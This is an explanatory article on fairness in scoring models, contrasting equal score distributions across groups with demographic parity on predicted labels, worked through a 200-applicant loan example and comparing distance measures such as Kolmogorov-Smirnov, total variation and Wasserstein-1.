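# Equal score distributions across groups, and how they differ from demographic parity on predicted labels

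## Scores, thresholds and groups

Score parity is a fairness condition that requires a model's scores to have the same distribution in every protected group, so that women and men, for example, would have equal shares of high, middling and low scores. Researchers also call it strong demographic parity or distributional parity. Ordinary demographic parity is a weaker condition that requires only equal shares of favorable decisions. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts often decide in two steps, in which a model gives each person a score and a cutoff then turns the score into a yes or a no. Someone checking for unequal treatment may therefore get different results from comparing scores than from comparing decisions.

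### From a score to a decision

A score is the number a model gives a person before any decision, such as a predicted probability that the person will repay a loan. It need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses the body mass index as an example. A formula turns height and weight into one number, and a doctor might treat anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. The 30 is a threshold, the cutoff above which a score leads to a positive decision. The resulting yes or no is the predicted label. With S for the score, t for the threshold and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the predicted label:

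Ŷ = 1 if S > t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

Whether a high score is good or bad depends on the industry. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, notes that a high credit score means a low risk of default, whereas a life insurer's score may be the probability of dying. In the loan examples below, a higher score favors the applicant, and a positive label means that the applicant gets the loan.

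Nothing in the model fixes the threshold. It depends on what mistakes cost. If a score s is an accurate probability of repayment, a loan brings the lender an expected s × gain − (1 − s) × loss, which is positive when

s > loss / (gain + loss).

If a default loses as much as a good loan earns, the break-even threshold is 1/2. *Classification*, in its example on US credit scores, assumes that a default costs six times what a good loan earns, which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 0.86. A guarantee covering most of the lender's losses would lower it to well below 1/2. Two lenders, or one lender in two different years, can therefore apply quite different thresholds to the same scores.

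### Two meanings of "label"

In this field, "label" can mean either a prediction or the outcome being predicted. *Classification* calls a classifier's output its "label or prediction", but a few pages later it uses "labeled data" for past cases whose results are already known. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online textbook chapter with worked code, distinguishes the two by writing Ŷ for predictions and Y for the "ground truth" labels. Here Y is the true outcome, meaning what happened or what somebody recorded, such as repayment or default. "Demographic parity on labels" concerns only Ŷ, the decision.

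The "true outcome" is often only an approximation. In the credit-score case, which uses Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people, a person counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on at least one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection account during the period. This is not the same as default. The scoring model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell whether its makers trained it to predict this outcome or a different one.

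A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive true outcome, and its selection rate is the share with the positive predicted label. If 60% of a group's loan applicants would repay and 45% get loans, its base rate is 60% and its selection rate is 45%. The lender knows the selection rate exactly but can only estimate the base rate, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

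### Protected groups

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law or an ethical rule forbids discrimination. For US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. An analyst records the characteristic as a variable, here G. G can also combine several characteristics, such as race and sex, with one group for each combination.

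The way people are divided into groups can change the finding. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) divided a well-known set of German credit records into young and old at age 25, because earlier researchers had found that this split allowed the most discrimination. A split at 40 might have shown much less.

Removing the characteristic from a model's inputs does not make the scores independent of it. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan wrote their chapter, visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One clue of that kind is almost useless for predicting a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can predict it with high accuracy. This is a good reason to compare groups on a model's outputs as well as its inputs.

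### Equal selection rates

Label parity is demographic parity on predicted labels: equal selection rates across groups at one given threshold. For two groups A and B,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B),

where the bar means "given that". With more than two groups, the equation has to hold for every pair. Real rates are almost never equal to the last decimal, so auditors report either the difference between the highest and the lowest selection rate or the ratio of the lowest to the highest. *Group Fairness Metrics* works through both for a model trained on synthetic hiring data. The model selects 22.6% of the men, 14.9% of the women and 10.8% of the non-binary applicants, which gives a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 0.48.

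The formula doesn't include the true outcome Y, so a perfect classifier violates label parity whenever base rates differ. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would repay a loan. A lender with perfect foresight who lends to exactly those people has selection rates of 60% and 50%. Whether this counts against the lender or the criterion depends on how far one trusts Y. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a Python library for fairness audits, describes two situations in which it makes sense to leave Y out. Either the records misrepresent people, or they are accurate but reflect unjust conditions. If neither is true, label parity may not be a meaningful measure.

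The idea entered computer science mainly through two papers, although researchers on educational testing had discussed similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called it statistical parity, meaning that the people who receive any given classification should have the same demographics as the whole population. Their formal version allows the two groups' distributions over outcomes to differ by at most a chosen amount ε. It applies to any set of outcomes, including a list of possible scores. They also thought parity inadequate on its own, partly because a firm can achieve it in interviews while taking little care to invite the strongest minority candidates. The poor results can then be used to justify future discrimination.

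Feldman and colleagues started from the legal concept of disparate impact, as in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had not explicitly decided by race but had hired on intelligence test scores and high school diplomas, both of which correlated with race. They turned the 80 percent rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, into a formula under which there is disparate impact if the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. This threshold is now used far beyond hiring, but according to Fairlearn it is only a limit for prima facie evidence in US employment cases and has no validity elsewhere.

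The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated the disparate-impact test from its fair-lending regulation effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

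### Two hundred loan applicants

Groups A and B each contain 100 loan applicants. A model has given every applicant one of four predicted probabilities of repayment.

| Score | People in A | People in B | Share of A at this score or lower | Share of B at this score or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

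The last two columns are the groups' distribution functions, F_A and F_B. For each value t, F_A(t) is the share of group A with a score of t or less. If we plot the score from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and the share of the group on the vertical axis, each function rises in steps. F_A is 0 until the score reaches 0.2, where it rises by 0.20. It then stays flat until 0.4, where it rises by another 0.30, and it reaches 1 at 0.9. F_B has a smaller first step than F_A, and its largest step is at 0.6.

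A vertical line at the lender's threshold t meets a group's staircase at height F(t), which is the share of the group that the lender turns down. The space above that height is the selection rate, 1 − F(t). Label parity at t therefore means that the two groups' staircases have the same height at that one point, F_A(t) = F_B(t).

The quantile function reverses F, taking a share p and returning a score. On the graph of F, this means going across from p on the vertical axis to the curve, then down to the score. If the group is lined up from lowest score to highest, the quantile function gives the score of the person a share p of the way along. (Where scores tie, the usual convention takes the lowest score t at which F(t) reaches p.) The 90th person has a score of 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, but the 15th person has a higher score in B, 0.4 compared with 0.2 in A.

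Quantile functions are useful for matching people who hold the same relative position in different groups. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with made-up SAT scores, in which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100 and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the women's quantile function gives 750 at the same share where the men's gives 500. Score distributions can also differ markedly between real groups, though in less regular ways. In the Federal Reserve data, the distribution function of credit scores depends strongly on race.

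Back to the lender, who still has to pick a threshold.

| Threshold | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 90% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.5, label parity holds exactly. At 0.8, an applicant from A is four times as likely to get a loan as one from B, and at 0.3, applicants from B are more likely to get one, though everyone's scores are the same at all three thresholds. An auditor who borrowed the 80 percent rule would pass the lender at 0.3 and 0.5 but fail it at 0.8. A lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan breaks even at 0.86, so it would also choose 20 people from A and 5 from B, for reasons unrelated to either group.

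Charpentier shows the same sensitivity in a toy dataset of 24 people. At the threshold with the fewest prediction errors, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates is zero. At the threshold where the selection rates are closest to equal, the ratio is one third, and the error rate rises from about 29% to 33%.

Comparing average scores does not solve the problem. The average is 0.52 in group A and 0.495 in group B, a gap few auditors would remark on, even though the groups differ fourfold at the 0.8 threshold. For numerical predictions, Charpentier calls equal averages a "weak" form of demographic parity and equal distributions a "strong" one. The two groups of applicants nearly satisfy the weak form but are far from satisfying the strong one.

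Some institutions also use the score after applying the threshold. Feldman and colleagues analyze the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about promotions. Candidates needed a combined score of at least 70% to be eligible, and the employer then filled the available positions in order of rank. Equal pass rates across groups would not have guaranteed equal promotion rates, because promotions depended on who ranked highest.

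Label parity equalizes selection rates only at the threshold in use, so a lender that meets it at 0.5 may not meet it after moving to 0.6. Score parity would equalize them at every threshold, which for these 200 applicants would mean making the two staircases coincide. Partial score parity applies only in a chosen region of scores or ranks, such as scores above 0.6 if the lender expects to set its threshold there.

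## What equal score distributions require

Score parity holds when the score S is statistically independent of the group G. For every set B of scores and any two groups a and b,

P(S ∈ B | G = a) = P(S ∈ B | G = b).

Equal score distributions require every group to have the same share of its members in any set of scores, whether that set is a single score or everything above 0.6. If 30% of one group scores exactly 0.6, then 30% of every other group does too. A person's score therefore gives no information about their group. If women are 40% of all applicants, they are also 40% of the applicants at each score.

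The definition allows the groups to share any distribution. For the 200 loan applicants, a lender could give group B the same distribution as group A by moving ten people in B from 0.4 to 0.2 and fifteen from 0.6 to 0.9. Giving all 200 people a score of 0.2 would also satisfy the definition. Score parity also depends on who applies, so a model that has it this year may no longer have it next year with different applicants.

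### Five equivalent statements

We can't check every possible set B, but for scores between 0 and 1, the following statements are equivalent, and some are much easier to check.

- Independence: for every set of scores, all groups have the same share of their members in the set.
- Equal distribution functions: F_a(t) = F_b(t) for every t.
- Equal selection rates at every threshold: P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b) for every t.
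- Equal interval shares: for any u < v, all groups have the same share of members who score above u and at most v.
- Equal quantile functions: Q_a(p) = Q_b(p) for every share p above 0 and up to 1.

To prove this, it is enough to show that each of the other statements is equivalent to equal distribution functions.

Selection rates are the simplest. Since the selection rate at t is 1 − F(t), two groups with the same F have the same selection rate at every t, and vice versa. (Some authors also select people who score exactly t. This makes no difference to the result, because the share scoring t or more is the limit of the shares scoring above u as u rises toward t, and the reverse limit works too.)

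The share of a group scoring above u and at most v is F(v) − F(u), where F is the group's distribution function, so groups with equal distribution functions have equal shares in every interval. Conversely, groups with equal shares in every interval have equal distribution functions, because nobody scores −1 or less and the share scoring above −1 and at most t is therefore F(t).

Q(p) is again the lowest score t at which F(t) reaches p. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026), which studies parity among high scores, uses the same convention. Q is defined from F alone, so groups with the same F have the same Q. We can also recover F from Q. F never falls, and where it jumps it takes the higher value, so Q(p) ≤ t exactly when F(t) ≥ p. F(t) is therefore the largest p for which Q(p) ≤ t, or zero if there is no such p. In group A of the loan applicants, the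 largest p for which Q(p) ≤ 0.4 is 0.50, so F_A(0.4) is 0.50.

Independence implies equal distribution functions because "all scores of t or less" is one of the sets B. The converse is harder to prove, since B could be a very irregular set. If there are only finitely many possible scores, the share of a group at one score is the height of the step in F there, and the share in B is the sum of the steps at the scores in B. In that case, two groups with the same distribution function have the same share in every set.

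Two groups have the same distribution of continuous scores if, for every t, they have the same probability of scoring t or less. When the groups have equal probabilities for a set of scores, they also have equal probabilities for everything outside it, by subtraction from 1. When they have equal probabilities for each set in a sequence of non-overlapping sets, they have equal probabilities for the union, by addition. The overlap of two sets of the form "t or less" also has that form, so Dynkin's π–λ theorem, a standard result in measure theory, extends this equality to every set of scores with a well-defined probability. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, use the same fact to replace independence with a condition on thresholds.

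There are still infinitely many thresholds, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as the main obstacle to enforcing the condition. For the loan applicants, only the thresholds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 matter, because selection rates can change only at scores that somebody has, and at 0.9 the lender selects nobody. The two groups' selection rates match at 0.4 but not at 0.2 or 0.6, so score parity fails.

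Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, study image classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence score is low. They prove that the share of answered images is equal across groups at every threshold if and only if the score is independent of the group. Their proof compares the overall rate with the lowest group's rate. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, the two are equal only when all the group rates are equal. With 12 groups, an auditor can therefore check this one difference at each threshold instead of comparing 66 pairs.

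### What score parity implies, and what does not imply it

Score parity gives label parity at every threshold. It also gives equal selection rates when an employer fills a fixed number of jobs in order of rank. The number of jobs determines the threshold, and every group has the same share of its members above that threshold, apart from ties and rounding.

This guarantee holds only if the threshold is the same for everyone and the decision depends only on the score. A lender that uses a threshold of 0.5 for one group and 0.6 for another can have unequal selection rates even if the score distributions are identical. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in practice people often use scores in a partly automated process and make the final decision themselves. If a loan officer also considers how long applicants have lived at their address, groups with identical score distributions can have different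 approval rates.

Score parity also implies equal average scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

mean of S = ∫₀¹ P(S > t) dt.

In group A of the loan applicants, the selection rate is 100% for thresholds below 0.2, 80% from 0.2 to 0.4, 50% from 0.4 to 0.6 and 20% from 0.6 to 0.9. The sum of each rate times the width of its range is 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.52, which is the group's mean score. If two groups have the same selection rate at every threshold, they must also have the same mean, median, variance and any other summary of the distribution.

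Label parity at one threshold does not guarantee score parity, and neither do equal mean scores. The first two examples below come from *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

| Scores in one group | Scores in the other | Mean scores | Selection rates at one threshold | Selection rates at another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 50% and 50% at 0.5 | 0% and 50% at 0.6 |
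| 0.4 (four people), 0.9 (one person) | 0.5 (six people) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 20% and 100% at 0.45 | 20% and 0% at 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% at 0.5 | 50% and 0% at 0.7 |

In an example from Han and colleagues, the scores 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 alternate between two groups. Label parity holds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.6. They report the gap at 0.6 as 0.67, but their data give 0.5. A gap of 0.67 is impossible here because, with two people in each group, the gap can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

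In the example with eleven people, one group has a single score of 0.9, which raises its mean, while its other members all score below everyone in the other group. Its selection rate is 80 percentage points lower than the other group's for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20 points higher from 0.5 to 0.9. The second range is four times as wide, so the differences cancel exactly and the means are equal. The last row shows that even label parity at 0.5 and equal means together do not guarantee equal score distributions.

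In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prevent this cancellation by averaging the absolute gap in selection rates over all thresholds. They prove that this average is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Distribution functions are continuous from the right, so if there is a gap at one threshold, some gap remains over a short range of thresholds just above it, which makes the average positive.

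These distinctions disappear if the score can only be 0 or 1. The mean score is then the selection rate, so parity of means and parity of distributions coincide for binary responses, as Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2024) note in *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions*. In this sense, label parity is score parity for a score that the lender has already rounded to 0 or 1.

### Changing the scale

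Lenders often convert probabilities into points. Suppose a lender turns each probability s into 300 + 550s points, so scores range from 300 to 850. An applicant has more than 575 points exactly when their probability is above 0.5. Every other points threshold also matches a probability threshold that selects the same applicants, so the selection rates are the same too.

The same argument works for any strictly increasing function h, as long as the lender applies it to everyone. Because h(S) ≤ h(t) exactly when S ≤ t, the share of a group at or below h(t) on the new scale is still F(t). If the groups had equal distribution functions before, they still do. Since h has an inverse, changing the scale can't create score parity either. Using a different h for each group can create or destroy score parity.

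Equal means are much more fragile. In the example with eleven people, both groups average 0.5. If we square every score, the ranking stays exactly the same, but the averages become 0.29 and 0.25. An auditor who compared only means would find no gap on one scale and a gap on the other, although the two scales can produce exactly the same decisions. This is a strong reason to prefer a condition on the whole distribution. (The size of a departure from score parity can still depend on the scale, for some ways of measuring it.)

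### The names

The condition predates most of its names. Dwork and colleagues' 2011 definition of statistical parity already covered it. Agarwal and colleagues credit two groups of researchers, in 2012 and 2013, with trying to fit models that satisfied full independence between the prediction and the protected characteristic, though without efficient algorithms or statistical guarantees. Others used weaker conditions, such as zero correlation between the two. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues defined "statistical parity" for regression, which predicts a number rather than a class, as full independence. They observed that any classifier made by thresholding a prediction that meets this definition also satisfies parity.

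Jiang and colleagues introduced the term "strong demographic parity" in the same year. They had noticed that researchers who wanted demographic parity often imposed equal mean scores instead, because constraints on yes-or-no predictions are hard to optimize. "Strong" means that the score, not just the predicted label, must be independent of group membership.

"Distributional parity", a term from Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, is broader than score parity. It requires the absolute gap between groups in a chosen rate, averaged over all thresholds, to be zero. The rate can be the selection rate, the true positive rate (the selection rate among people whose true outcome is positive) or the false positive rate (the selection rate among people whose true outcome is negative). Distributional parity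 is the same as score parity only when the chosen rate is the selection rate.

Many authors write only "demographic parity". Han et al. and Le Nhat et al. use it to mean equal score distributions, whereas *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) treats it as another name for equal acceptance rates, along with "group fairness" and "benchmarking". *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists "independence", "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" as synonyms. The safest way to tell which meaning is intended is to check whether the formula contains the score or the predicted label.

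### Scores that pass the test anyway

A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies score parity, as does one that draws each person's score at random from the same distribution. Both are useless to a lender, so score parity isn't a sufficient reason to use a model.

Requiring parity sometimes leaves few options besides a useless score. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that advertises better loan terms to people with good credit, in a population where almost the entire minority group has poor credit. If the lender must satisfy parity and treat people with similar credit alike, it can do little except show everyone the same advertisement or enter everyone in the same lottery.

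Adding noise to a score can also make a model look better. The noise weakens the score's connection with the group, so the gaps between groups shrink, but the score also becomes less informative. Sahoo and colleagues therefore test whether a new confidence score does better than added noise. They mix the original score's rank with a random number in varying proportions and look for a mixture that does at least as well as the new score on both the coverage gap and the error rate, and better on one of them. For photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, they found no such mixture. On a second set of photographs, they found one for one of the three models. Their groups were backgrounds and settings rather than people, but the same comparison would be a sensible check on any model advertised as having smaller gaps.

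A more troubling case is a score that is informative in one group and random in the other. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom would repay a loan. The model gives 50 people in each group a score of 0.9 and the other 50 a score of 0.1.

| | People scoring 0.9 | Of these, would repay | People scoring 0.1 | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Group B | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

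The score distributions are identical, so score parity holds. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 50 people in each group. In A, five of them default, and the lender turns away five people who would have repaid. In B, both numbers are 25. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, the lender's profit on A equals the earnings from 15 good loans, and its loss on B equals the earnings from 125. The lender might conclude that people in B are bad risks, although they are as likely to repay as people in A.

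Equal score distributions can hide poor selection within one group, even if nobody intends it. Dwork and colleagues describe an organization that looks for talented people by selecting those who studied economics. In one group, the most talented students go into finance, while in the other they go into science and engineering. The organization can select equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in one of them, because it doesn't know that studying economics indicates different things in the two groups. Comparing the two score distributions would not reveal the problem at any threshold, so an auditor needs data on true outcomes.

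Score parity can also hold for sex and for race separately but fail for combinations of the two. Suppose each cell of this table represents 50 people, and everyone in a cell has the same score.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Women | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Score distributions can be identical for men and women, and for white and Black applicants, but differ between subgroups such as white men and white women. Suppose there are equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. All the white men and Black women score 0.8, and everyone else has the same score below 0.5. An auditor who compared men with women and then white with Black applicants would find identical distributions both times, because half of each group scores 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, every white man and Black woman gets a loan, and no white woman or Black man does. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*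 (2017) named this kind of problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

Defining G as the combination of sex and race fixes this, because score parity then has to hold across all four groups. Parity for sex and for race follows. For example, the distribution function for women is a weighted average of those for white women and Black women, so if all four groups have the same distribution function, women as a whole have it too.

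The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands already make 40 groups, and some may contain very few people. Instead of listing every subgroup, an auditor can search for the worst-treated one. For predicted labels, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* shows that this search is essentially the same problem as predicting the decisions better than chance from people's characteristics. If a simple rule based on sex and race predicts who gets a loan better than chance, that rule picks out a subgroup with an unusual selection rate. The search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods can often do it, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey. The survey also cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often achieved parity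 on each characteristic separately but left substantial gaps between the combined groups.

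## Measuring the gap between two score distributions

Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same score distribution. Even if everyone's score were drawn at random from the same distribution, two groups of 100 would differ a little by chance. An auditor therefore needs to measure how far apart the distributions are. Several measures are in use, and for the 200 loan applicants the largest value is ten times the smallest.

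| Measure | Question it answers | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | How far apart can the selection rates be at one threshold? | 0.15 |
| Largest interval gap | How far apart can the groups' shares in one range of scores be? | 0.25 |
| Total variation | How far apart can the groups' shares in any set of scores be? | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | How far apart are the selection rates on average over all thresholds? | 0.065 |
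| Mean difference | How far apart are the average scores? | 0.025 |

### The largest gap

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two distribution functions:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|.

The selection rate at t is 1 − F(t), so this distance is also the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold. The two loan groups' selection rates differ by 10 percentage points for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4, are equal from 0.4 to 0.6, and differ by 15 points from 0.6 to 0.9, which is the largest gap at any threshold. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) uses this distance to define approximate score parity, with a tolerance ε that is zero for exact parity. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) reports it as the measure of disparity in all its experiments.

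Some researchers compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. Agarwal and colleagues' relaxed version of parity, described in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), limits how far a group's distribution function may differ from the whole population's. This gives smaller numbers. If the two loan groups are the same size, the overall function is halfway between theirs, so each group is 0.075 from it. If B were 95% of all applicants, B would be 0.0075 from the overall function and A about 0.14.

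The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance doesn't limit gaps within a range of scores to the same amount. Suppose the lender sends everyone scoring above 0.2 and at most 0.6 to a loan officer for review. That is 60% of group A and 85% of group B, a gap of 0.25. But the gap in an interval can never be more than twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. To prove this, let D(t) = F_A(t) − F_B(t). The gap in the share scoring above u and at most v is

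|D(v) − D(u)| ≤ |D(v)| + |D(u)| ≤ 2 × KS.

For the loan applicants, D is 0.10 at a threshold of 0.2 and −0.15 at a threshold of 0.6. Because the signs differ, the two gaps add up to 0.25, a little under the maximum of 0.30. If the same group had the higher selection rate at every threshold, D would never change sign, and no interval gap could exceed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) defines total variation as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, an event can be any set of scores, including scattered ones. The largest difference comes from the set of all scores that are more common in A than in B, which are 0.2 and 0.9. These scores cover 40% of A and 15% of B, so the total variation is 0.25. This is also the smallest share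 of one group whose scores would have to change for its distribution to match the other group's, which is 25 people in B.

Here the largest interval gap equals the total variation, because the scores that are more common in B, 0.4 and 0.6, are neighbors. In the earlier example, where 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 alternate between two groups, total variation is 1, its maximum, while no interval gap exceeds 0.5. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold would never treat 0.35 and 0.55 alike and 0.45 differently, so total variation is too strict for most lenders.

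### The average gap and the number of changed decisions

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance that the scores in one group must move to give the group the other's distribution. It is also called the earth mover's distance, after the work of shoveling one pile of earth into the shape of another. As before, B can match A if ten people move from 0.4 to 0.2 and fifteen from 0.6 to 0.9. Averaged over all 100 people in B, the distance moved is

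(10 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.065.

The average gap in selection rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is also 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.065. Proposition 1 of Jiang and colleagues shows that these two quantities are always equal for scores between 0 and 1. It also shows that they equal the smallest expected share of decisions that change when one group's scores are adjusted to match the other's distribution, if the threshold is chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 1.

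Suppose a person's score moves from 0.6 to 0.9, and the decision threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The decision changes only if the threshold falls between the two scores, which has probability 0.3, the distance moved. The expected share of changed decisions therefore equals the average distance moved, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

When group B's scores are moved to match group A's distribution, the share of B whose decision changes, averaged over thresholds, is at least the average gap. At threshold t, the selection rate in B has to go from 1 − F_B(t) to 1 − F_A(t), so the decision must change for at least a share |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| of the group. Averaging this minimum share over t gives the average gap.

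Third, one way of moving the scores reaches this limit. Line up each group from lowest score to highest, and give the person a share p of the way along B the score of the person a share p of the way along A. A person's score then goes from Q_B(p) to Q_A(p). Because Q(p) ≤ t exactly when p ≤ F(t), the decision at threshold t changes only for people whose p lies between F_A(t) and F_B(t). They make up exactly |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| of the group, which completes the proof. (Jiang and colleagues assume continuous scores. With ties, somebody has to choose, perhaps by lot, which ten of the forty people at 0.4 to move.)

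For group B, the expected number of changed decisions is 6.5 out of 100. The actual number is 10 at a threshold of 0.3, none at 0.5 and 15 at 0.8. A lender that knows it will set its threshold near 0.86 should use the 15 rather than the average.

The third step also makes the Wasserstein-1 distance easy to compute. If the groups are the same size, it is the average absolute difference between their scores after both lists are sorted and paired in order. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz mostly use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared difference. For the loan applicants it is 0.13, twice the Wasserstein-1 distance, so it matters which one a paper reports.

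### Why the mean difference is weakest

The Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.065 is the sum of 0.045 from thresholds where A has the higher selection rate and 0.020 from thresholds where B does. The difference between these two parts, 0.025, is the difference between the average scores. The mean difference can therefore never be larger than the Wasserstein-1 distance, and the two are equal only when one group's selection rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, report the two parts separately, which seems a good habit. Here, about 69% of the distance is to the disadvantage of B and 31% to the disadvantage of A.

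Han and colleagues prove the same inequality. They add that the gap in selection rates equals the mean difference at some threshold, but this requires continuous distribution functions. Among the loan applicants, the gap is always 0, 0.10 or 0.15, so it never equals the mean difference of 0.025.

For scores between 0 and 1, the mean difference is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, so it is at most the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the maximum gap between them. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most the largest interval gap, which is at most total variation. A small total variation therefore guarantees that all the other measures are small.

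### ABPC and ABCC

Han and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that are now common in machine learning papers. ABPC, the area between the probability density curves, is

ABPC = ∫₀¹ |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| dx,

where a density f shows how thickly a group's scores are concentrated around each value. ABCC, the area between the cumulative distribution curves, is

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx.

ABCC and ABPC are older distances under new names. ABCC is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is 0.065 for the loan applicants. ABPC is twice the total variation distance and ranges from 0 to 2. The applicants have only four possible scores, so a sum replaces the integral, and the differences in shares add up to 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.50. Han and colleagues call ABPC "total variation", without the factor of one half, so readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

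With more than two groups, conventions differ again. Han and colleagues average the gaps over all pairs of groups, while Jiang and colleagues add them up. For ordinary logistic regression, Jiang and colleagues' totals were 0.103 on German credit data with two age groups and 0.806 on US census data with four groups by race and sex. The second total is about eight times the first, but it covers six pairs instead of one, so the average gap per pair is 0.134. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between any two groups. The largest distance is the safest choice for an auditor worried about one badly treated group, because an average over many pairs can hide it.

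### Which measures depend on the scale

A strictly increasing change of scale leaves the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and total variation unchanged, but not the Wasserstein-1 distance. On the lender's scale from 300 to 850 points, a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.065 becomes about 36 points. Dividing by the length of the scale, 550, recovers the original distance, but this doesn't work when a change of scale stretches some parts more than others.

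Becker and colleagues at the German credit bureau Schufa warn that a firm could exploit this by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are close and shrinking the parts where they are far apart. For the loan applicants, the firm could do this by replacing the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.09, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.91.

| Measure | Original scores | Squared scores | 0.09, 0.10, 0.90, 0.91 |
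|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.0025 |
| Mean difference | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.0005 |
| Standardized (Becker and colleagues) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The Wasserstein-1 distance falls by 96%, although nobody's place in the ranking has changed. The standardized measure in the last row avoids this by choosing thresholds differently. Instead of treating every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it draws one applicant at random from both groups together and uses that person's score as the threshold. Thirty of the 200 applicants score 0.2, where the gap is 0.10, and 75 score 0.6, where it is 0.15. At the other two scores there is no gap, so the average is

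(30 × 0.10 + 75 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.071.

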